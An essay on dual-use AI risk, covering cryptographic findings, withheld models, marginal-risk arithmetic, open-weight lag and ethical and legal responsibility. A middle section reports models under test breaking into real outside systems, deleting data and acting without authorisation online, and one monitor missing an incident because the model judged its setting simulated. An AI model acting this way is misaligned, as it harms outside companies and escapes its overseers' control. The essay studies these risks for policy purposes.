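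### Weaknesses in cryptography

A short delay suits software flaws because someone can patch them, usually within weeks. Weaknesses in cryptography are harder to fix. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public and do not name the affected algorithms.

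The remedy is to switch to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which rests on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish switching several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less money and expertise, so withholding may have to last for years to protect them.

Anthropic had handled earlier findings very differently, publishing them in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people already rely on. Publishing the July attacks therefore did little harm and helped cryptographers choose better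 standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway.

Neither company discloses in the joint statement whether it trained its models for this skill. They write only that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so the skill could be a byproduct of other training or the result of deliberate training. Cryptanalysis would certainly suit reinforcement learning, since some results are easy to check. Green points out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. Subtler results are harder to check, though a computer-checked proof can help, as in much recent AI mathematics.

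It is unclear what removing such a skill would mean. The RSA system, for example, is secure only while nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. A faster way to find them would be a discovery in number theory, and a model could make it even if its training data never mentioned RSA. A developer could filter out papers on breaking codes, which would remove many known techniques and probably slow the model's progress. But a user could still state the problem as pure mathematics. To keep the model from working on it, the developer would have to remove much of the model's ability to do mathematics, and with it a good deal of its ability in science and programming.

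Unlearning has a further problem here, because a forget set can't include a weakness that nobody has found yet. Once someone finds it, the developer can keep that result out of later training data, but this doesn't remove the skill needed to find it, so another model might find the same weakness again. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but a classifier would also have trouble recognizing such a request if it looked like an algebra question.

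### Models that are withheld but still in use

The main objection to withholding a model is that it still exists. Staff work with it, and testers measure its most dangerous skills, usually with the safeguards turned off. In 2026, several models broke into real computer systems during such tests.

| Model under test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
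| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen outside systems installed its malicious software, and it got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records |
| Unreleased Anthropic research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems |
| Claude Mythos 5, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
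| Meta model in development | Broke into an outside system |

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and OpenAI later admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Inquirer (2026). The break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July it found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth that dated from January, so one of its models had attacked outsiders more than half a year before it noticed. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes the Meta case. In that case and Anthropic's four, someone had left internet access open by mistake, while the UK institute had allowed it on purpose.

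These models were probably more dangerous in testing than they would have been in public. Anthropic reports Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its first three incidents, and OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The testers had also told the models to attack something, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

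Both companies responded with partial halts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes pausing cyber evaluations, and some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, while it added a classifier that stops a model from trying to leave its test environment. OpenAI now runs monitors on its strongest models whenever they are trained or tested with software tools. This adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. OpenAI expects staff to stop the work if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

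Newer models also behave better, though not well enough to rely on. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

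These incidents are among the better arguments for removing the capability. A model that couldn't attack software well would be much less likely to break into a stranger's computer by mistake, whoever was running it. Vetting helps a developer judge the people who use a model, but it doesn't offer the same protection against the model's mistakes. Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for its approved partners too, and at the end of August Anthropic was still working out what precautions they should take.

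### Who chooses the trusted users

Vetted access also lets a private company decide who gets the best defences. The launch partners in Project Glasswing were mostly very large American companies, and some sell security products in competition with firms that did not get the model. Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations by June. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

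Anthropic replies that it picked organisations whose software many others depend on. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who would never pass the vetting. This is a good answer for shared software, but the updates don't help a small hospital whose weak points are reused passwords and a badly configured network, since software suppliers can't fix those.

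The companies also earn money from the arrangement. OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic charges for Mythos models and sells a scanning tool built on its public models. A company that decides who may buy protection against capabilities like its own model's has a conflict of interest, even if it chooses carefully. It may favour big customers, or keep a restriction longer than necessary because scarcity makes the product look powerful.

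The secrecy over cryptography raises the same worry more sharply. The Rupture Brief, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), warns that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint notice from the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption cannot check for itself. But publishing the methods would give attackers the same information before the bank could act on it.

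When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run this kind of work, which would reduce the conflict of interest. Open applications, like those for the Cyber Verification Program, also help smaller firms, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. A government would not necessarily choose more fairly. The June order restricted access by nationality, so it excluded a hospital's security team in an allied country as well as the hackers it was meant to stop.

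## Accepting the skill because others will have it or defenders need it

Keeping a model from the public protects people only until somebody else offers an equally capable one. Some people therefore argue for release. They reason that if criminals will soon get the skill elsewhere, withholding it does little good and keeps defenders from using it in the meantime.

### A worked example of marginal risk

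Marginal risk compares two futures:

marginal risk = E[harm if the developer releases] − E[harm if it doesn't]

E stands for expected harm, the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The second term isn't zero, because attackers have other models, older tools and their own skill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can build exploits, and considers the effects over the next two years. Attackers with unrestricted use of such a model cause an extra $20 million of damage a month. The developer could instead durably remove the skill before release, at a one-off cost of $150 million.

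| | Rivals match the skill after 3 months | Rivals match it after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if the developer releases the skill | 24 × $20m = $480m | 24 × $20m = $480m |
| Damage if it doesn't | 21 × $20m = $420m | 6 × $20m = $120m |
| Marginal risk | $60m | $360m |
| Better choice | Leave the skill in | Remove it |

The break-even point is 7.5 months. A developer that thinks 3 and 18 months equally likely faces an expected marginal risk of $210 million, so it should pay for the removal despite a 50% chance that the money will be wasted.

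A developer can discount the harm from a dangerous skill because rivals have it only if the same attackers can get it from those rivals without effective safeguards. A competitor's equally skilled model behind good classifiers hardly reduces the harm that the developer's own model adds. The developer must also discount the benefits in the same way. If a rival's model will help defenders just as well from month three, the developer can take credit for only three months of better defence. People who make this argument often discount the harm but count the benefit in full.

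### Whether rivals had the skill in April 2026

After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several cyber tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to check this. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% confidence intervals are wide (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

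Mythos Preview had looked equal to GPT-5.5 partly because some testers used an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners was much stronger. Both models also scored near the maximum on several tests, so the gap appeared only on newer, harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because models already scored near the top of the public benchmarks for it. Epoch AI instead counted published vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of usage, and an equally expensive search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising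 a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a whole project. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

In April, then, others could already more or less find flaws, but they could not build exploits. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor and block its users.

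### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker's most important alternative is an open-weight model, since nobody can watch its users or switch it off. Researchers usually measure how far it lags behind closed models by counting the time between its release and that of the first closed model that did equally well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures general ability.

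| Source | Comparison | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry | Index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

These figures understate the lag behind the best models in existence, because companies may reach a given score privately long before they release anything. AISI also warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's recent jump.

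Open models came close within weeks. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. Beren Millidge had predicted in April that open models could catch up this way, though he allowed about a year for it.

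GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos on some tests than on others. Anthropic found that it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, it was level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%). CyberGym leaves little room for higher scores, so ExploitBench is the better guide. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that is not quite comparable.

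GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.

A rival without meaningful safeguards therefore arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. At the invented rate of $20 million a month, publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have added about $100 million of damage. Publishing an equal model in December would add almost nothing, if GLM-5.3 is as capable as Anthropic's 12% figure indicates. The argument doesn't apply to a model well ahead of GLM-5.3.

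### Fuzzers and the case for defenders

A skill might be worth spreading even before rivals have it if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with fuzzers, which feed software huge amounts of random input and watch for crashes. When people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some worried that attackers would find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence, and OSS-Fuzz runs them continuously on important open-source projects.

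Anthropic's researchers expect language models to follow the same course. They think defenders will gain more than attackers once the field settles down, because defenders can fix bugs before new code ships. In the short term, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly, and the researchers say the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

The comparison with fuzzers supports the long-run prediction better than it supports early release. A fuzzer produces a crash, which a skilled person then needs time to turn into an attack. That delay gave defenders time to patch. Mythos Preview can do both jobs overnight. Defenders still have advantages, since a software company can search its code before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one missed flaw, or an old machine that nobody updates.

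Others argue that restriction puts defenders at a disadvantage. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted approach that Mythos represents, and said that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that defenders were denied the best model just as attackers gained an open one that nobody can shut off. His complaint is strongest against a policy that restricts closed models and ignores open ones, but it doesn't justify publishing the better model's weights too, because giving more defenders vetted access would address it.

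Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

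### Why patching speed decides the balance

Papadatos's point about the hospital matters most after a fix becomes public. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was, and users stay exposed until they install the update:

days exposed = days until the update is installed − days needed to build an exploit

Suppose building an exploit from a published fix used to take an expert 21 days and now takes a model two days. A hospital that updates every 30 days would be exposed for 28 days instead of 9, and a browser whose updates reach users within a week would be exposed for five days instead of none.

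The two days are realistic. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer. This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It cost about $1,000 in computing per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

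Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000, and the attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. A similar effort against Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them and to release updates faster, but make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

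Their result also suggests that finding a flaw doesn't always help defenders. If a model finds a thousand flaws, attackers can study the thousand fixes that follow, and those fixes protect only people who install them promptly. For open-source software, the problem starts before a fix is released, because maintainers are still working through a large backlog of reports.

So far, attack and defence have both sped up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and of exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google's figure of almost 100% growth in exploitations. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that so many serious flaws and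 break-ins became public in October that some experts named the month "Black October". None of this shows how much of the increase came from open-weight models, or whether defenders are falling behind.

By the end of October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was less comfortable with his claim, made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He had argued that a leak would have caused more security incidents, but that this would have been "an acceleration" rather than a step change in risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. But he admits to being nervous and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced overhaul of how the industry works with software.

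Lambert's distinction is less decisive than it seems for a developer deciding whether to release, because marginal risk includes the harm from acceleration. Five months of extra attacks on hospitals that can't patch quickly would be a serious harm even if the same attacks were bound to start in September.

### Persuasion and virology

Developers also accept a skill because they judge it tolerable regardless of what rivals do. OpenAI made such a decision about persuasion in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for before release. The earlier version tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. It graded each from low to critical and allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had already scored medium for persuasion, one grade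 below the level that would have blocked their release.

The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria badly, since propaganda is old and its effects are gradual and hard to measure. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

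Critics told Fortune at the time that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said language models were growing more persuasive and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, said the decision ignored how much more dangerous persuasion is for children or for people in authoritarian states. But an anonymous safety researcher found it reasonable, since nobody knows how to test persuasion well before release.

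Testing is difficult, which is a fair reason to rely more on monitoring, but OpenAI can't monitor its two gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August 2025. The five criteria are suited to preventing sudden disasters. Gradual harm can also be very large, so a risk that doesn't meet them may still be serious.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates and most of them novices in biology. The researchers assigned 77 to work with language models and 76 to use only the internet, then offered both groups 39 sessions in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Because the comparison group had the internet, the trial directly measured uplift, which is what the models added to the resources people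 already had.

The models made no significant difference. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. Only four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the result.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices a virologist's skills, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. With nine successes in total, a trial of this size could have detected only a very large difference. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap that just missed statistical significance.

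The result also applies only to the models and people in the trial. Someone with a few years of laboratory training might get much more from the same model, because they would know what to ask and could carry out the instructions. Later models, such as Claude Opus 5, are better at the relevant skills. The trial ran in the summer of 2025 and its results came out the following February, after companies had released newer models. A developer relying on a null result like this would have to repeat the trial for each big improvement, and each repeat would take longer than the usual gap between releases.

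### When every developer reasons the same way

Marginal risk can understate the damage developers do together, even when each estimates its own marginal risk correctly. Suppose two developers each have a model with a dangerous skill. If either one publishes the weights, attackers will do $100 million of damage. A second release adds only $2 million, because attackers already have what they need. Each developer expects the other to publish, correctly puts its own marginal risk at $2 million, and publishes. The two estimates add up to $4 million, but the releases lead to $102 million of damage that would not have happened if both developers had withheld their weights.

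Neither developer miscalculated. Each one's forecast about the other came true because both acted on their forecasts. This is a collective action problem, in which choices that look reasonable individually produce a result that everyone could have avoided by coordinating.

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined arguments like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his case of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases the current to every victim by an amount too small to feel. Together, the presses leave every victim in agony, yet each torturer can truthfully say that his press made no noticeable difference to anyone. In another case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter changed whether he died.

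Parfit thinks it would be absurd to conclude that nobody in these cases did wrong. He says people should ask both whether an act harms anyone by itself and whether it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. On his view, a torturer who believes that enough others will press their buttons has no excuse, and that belief is part of what makes pressing the button wrong.

AI developers are more like the shooters than the torturers, because there are few of them and one release of open weights can cause most of the damage.

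One reply is that the objection applies to predictions that others will have the skill, and has much less force when they already have it. GLM-5.3's weights have been public since August and nobody can recall them, so a developer that publishes an equal model now isn't relying on a prediction that its own choice helps to fulfil. "Others have it" is therefore a much better excuse than "others will have it", and developers should have to show which of the two they mean.

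Another reply is that a lone developer's restraint achieves nothing and may just lose it customers to a less careful company. Parfit doesn't ask for pointless sacrifices. He thinks that when people can do good only by acting together, each ought to join in if enough others will. But restraint usually achieves a delay, as it did with Mythos Preview, and the delay helps if defenders use it.

A developer can also argue that its own release doesn't belong to the harmful set, because it keeps the weights private and runs good classifiers. This is the best of the replies, as long as the release doesn't help less careful rivals catch up. In the earlier case where rivals match the skill after 18 months, if safeguards cut the damage from the developer's own model to $2 million a month until then, the marginal risk falls from $360 million to $36 million. But if rivals train on the model's outputs and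 arrive after 12 months instead, the marginal risk rises to $144 million. Three-quarters of that comes from the rivals' earlier arrival, which a calculation that treats their plans as fixed would leave out.

Developers could escape the problem by each promising to hold back as long as the others do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 does nearly the opposite by allowing the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. But if several companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them. A law that binds every developer would encourage restraint more reliably than promises, and a company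 that says it releases a dangerous skill only because its rivals will has good reason to support such a law.

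## What a developer answers for when the harm was foreseen but not intended

A developer that keeps a dangerous skill in its model may say that it never meant anyone to misuse the skill, and that anyone who does is to blame. Philosophers have long argued about how far a good intention excuses a bad result that the person foresaw. American courts are beginning to face a similar question about AI.

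### The doctrine of double effect

The best-known account of when people may cause harm they don't intend is the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim only to save their own life and use no more force than they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four conditions, from a Catholic reference work, for an act that has both a good effect and a bad one. In plainer words:

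1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person doesn't intend the bad effect, and would avoid it if they could get the good effect without it.
3. The good effect doesn't come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

A pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, can meet these conditions. He can't meet them if he bombs the civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, even if the same number die, because he is then using their deaths as a means.

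The doctrine excuses only some unintended harms, though people often misread it as excusing all of them. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of painkiller can't defend herself by saying she only wanted to stop the pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible versions also require people to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that they must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to do so. These requirements are the demanding part of the doctrine for an AI developer, because removal, safeguards and vetted access are all possible alternatives to releasing the skill to everyone.

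### A chemist's solvent

Suppose a chemist makes an excellent solvent for cleaning machinery, but the process leaves a poison in it that a buyer with modest skill could extract. She has no use for the poison and could filter it out at some cost. She sells the solvent unfiltered, and a buyer uses the poison to kill someone.

Selling solvent is an ordinary trade, so the seller meets the first condition, as does a company that trains a general-purpose model. She also meets the third, because her customers use the solvent to clean their machines and gain nothing from the murder. Similarly, programmers benefit from a model's skill and not from other people's attacks.

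The second condition is harder to meet. She doesn't want anyone to die, but she also has to show that she couldn't have sold a good solvent without the poison. If the filter costs a few pence a bottle, she can't show that. If it would double the price, her case depends on the fourth condition and on whether a cheaper precaution, such as selling only to licensed workshops, would have protected people nearly as well.

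If the poison were also the ingredient that dissolves the grease, the chemist couldn't filter it out without ruining the solvent. This corresponds to a model whose dangerous and useful capabilities are completely entangled. The chemist would still have to choose whether to sell the solvent to everyone, only to licensed workshops, or to no one. Entanglement would excuse her for not filtering the solvent, but not for selling it to anyone who asked.

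Saying "We did not train for it" does little to help a developer's case here. The second condition concerns whether the developer intends the attacks, and a developer can intend the skill without intending the attacks. A company that deliberately taught its model to build exploits so that defenders could test their own software would meet that part of the condition as easily as a company whose model picked up the skill by accident. The origin of the skill matters more when considering what alternatives the developer had, because a company that built training tasks for exploits could have left them out.

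Judgments about what a company intended are also unreliable. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who dislikes Anthropic may therefore decide that it meant to build a hacking tool, while an admirer with the same evidence may call the hacking skill a side effect of the model's programming ability.

### How long a skill stays a surprise

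A developer can foresee harm without intending it. Miller and Selgelid's *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007) discusses a case where researchers arguably could not have foreseen the harm. Australian scientists wanted an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice. They added a single gene, which helps regulate the immune system, to a mild mousepox virus. The new virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even mice that had been vaccinated. The result, published in 2001, raised the fear that the same change would let smallpox overcome its vaccine.

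Miller and Selgelid suggest that nobody could realistically have predicted this from research on mouse contraception. But anyone who adds that gene to a related virus today knows what might happen, so they can't claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

AI developers have had plenty of warning about their models' cyber skills. OpenAI's models went from 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned that coming models might be able to help with complex break-ins or exploits for unknown flaws. Anthropic thinks Claude Opus 5's skill probably came from general improvement, without any special training. If so, the company should expect its next, generally better model to have more of it.

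Surprise at a model's skill may also excuse a developer for training the model, but not for releasing it. Release is a separate decision, and a company that tests its models properly should know about any major skill by then. Even if Mythos Preview's skill at exploits surprised Anthropic during training, the company had measured it before giving partners access.

Anyone who can foresee a harm has to weigh it. Miller and Selgelid describe a crude way to measure the danger of a piece of research, which is to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. They would then weigh that danger against the intended benefits. They also warn that such probabilities are hard to estimate, partly because attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

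They would rather avoid the trade-off where possible, through what they call "designing-in ethics". For example, instead of either suppressing a dangerous result or publishing it in full, a journal might publish it in a form that only people with security clearance can replicate. Similarly, a developer could switch on a virology module only for vetted laboratories, though nobody has yet shown that this works in a frontier model.

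### Acts, omissions and other people's crimes

Some philosophers would give the harm from misuse less than its full weight. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, a collection edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), Thomas Douglas lists three reasons a researcher might give for this: the researcher only foresaw the harm, the researcher only allowed it, or someone else did the wrong. Douglas doesn't decide whether these are good reasons. He also warns that people who estimate risks and benefits tend to favour themselves, which is a reason not to leave the estimate to the company that wants to release the model.

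The claim that a developer only allows the harm relies on the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a developer that trains and releases a model with a dangerous skill has acted, even if it never worked on that skill directly. The chemist was not a bystander either, because she made and sold the bottle, and leaving the poison in was part of how she did both. A company that noticed the skill in a rival's model and kept quiet would have a better claim to have only allowed the harm.

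The point about other people's wrongdoing is more serious, because an attack on a hospital is the attacker's choice. In another chapter of the same collection, Suzanne Uniacke says she thinks dual-use research is not a typical case of double effect, since the harm is usually less certain and somebody else has to decide to cause it. She compares it to bartending, where even the most careful bartender can be almost certain of one day serving someone who then drives drunk.

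Uniacke contrasts the bartender with someone who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that the Gestapo will torture a hostage in response. The refusal doesn't give the Gestapo the means to torture the hostage, whereas the bartender supplies the alcohol. She concludes that a person must answer for harm done by others if the harm is reasonably foreseeable and the person's own action provides the means or opportunity for it.

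Answering for the harm here means taking it into account beforehand and being able to justify the decision afterwards. The developer doesn't always deserve blame, because the justification may be good. But someone who supplied the means has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm.

A developer that releases a model able to build exploits can foresee that someone will use it to attack others. The developer also provides the means, at least to attackers who couldn't have got them elsewhere. The attacker is still the worse wrongdoer, but the developer must still justify its decision. On Uniacke's view, its duty would also continue after the release. A company that learns of a new way round its classifiers has to fix them, because it supplied the tool they guard.

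Sometimes a developer has no criminal user to blame for the harm. In 2026, for example, models under test broke into outside companies' systems, although nobody had asked them to attack those companies.

Scientists have often answered such worries by saying that it isn't their job to judge how others use their work. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view "scientific isolationism" and examines whether anything can justify it. A division of labour might justify it if someone else reliably did the judging. But this defence is weak for AI developers at present because, as the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), society relies heavily on them to discover and reduce the risks of their models.

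### Negligence and the Hand formula

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable injury, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the company meant any harm.

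Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A company should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, P is the size of the reduction. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, counts the cost of content filters, human oversight and similar safeguards as part of B. It also treats a failure to test a model against jailbreaks as strong evidence of negligence.

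In this formula, the burden of a precaution includes only the benefits that it would sacrifice. If the chemist's filter leaves the solvent just as good, the value of clean machinery is no reason to do without the filter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will defend even large risks by pointing to the enormous benefits of AI, but those benefits count only to the extent that a precaution would reduce them.

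The burden of a precaution includes the benefits it sacrifices, even when those benefits would go to people other than the developer. In a negligence case about bug-finding, the burden of removing the capability would include the loss of defenders' ability to find and fix flaws with it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because of these wider benefits. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been, and he worries that this would push developers to hold back powerful functions that help the public.

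*Unsettled Law* (2024) notes that reasonable precautions are hard to define in practice for a technology with so many uses. Hypothetical figures can at least show where people would disagree.

### Four responses compared

Suppose a developer runs a model on its own servers and expects to sell access for a year. "Chance of attack" is the probability of one serious attack that wouldn't have happened without the model. The burden includes the developer's costs and whatever its users lose. The last three columns add the burden to the expected loss, for three sizes of loss.

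| Response | Burden | Chance of attack | Total if the loss is $2bn | Total if it is $20bn | Total if it is $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the skill | $0 | 10% | $200m | $2,000m | $10,000m |
| Refusal training and classifiers | $30m | 2% | $70m | $430m | $2,030m |
| Remove the skill | $150m | 1% | $170m | $350m | $1,150m |
| Withhold from all but vetted users | $400m | 0.5% | $410m | $500m | $900m |

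Refusal training and classifiers are the cheapest response if the loss would be between about $400 million and $12 billion. Removing the capability is cheapest for losses between $12 billion and $50 billion, and withholding the model is cheapest for larger losses.

The other estimates can change the ranking too. With a loss of $2 billion, removal would rank above the classifiers if its burden fell below $50 million, or if the chance of attack with the classifiers were above 7% instead of 2%. Either estimate would have to change by a factor of three or four, while the loss would have to grow sixfold to have the same effect. But the loss is probably the least certain estimate, because a ransomware attack might do millions of dollars of damage and an engineered pandemic could do trillions.

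Weighing the possible harm against the burden of removal favours different responses for different skills. Virology skills could lead to a huge loss, and removing them would be a fairly low burden. Removing bug-finding would be a much greater burden, and most of the attacks it enables would do far less damage than a pandemic.

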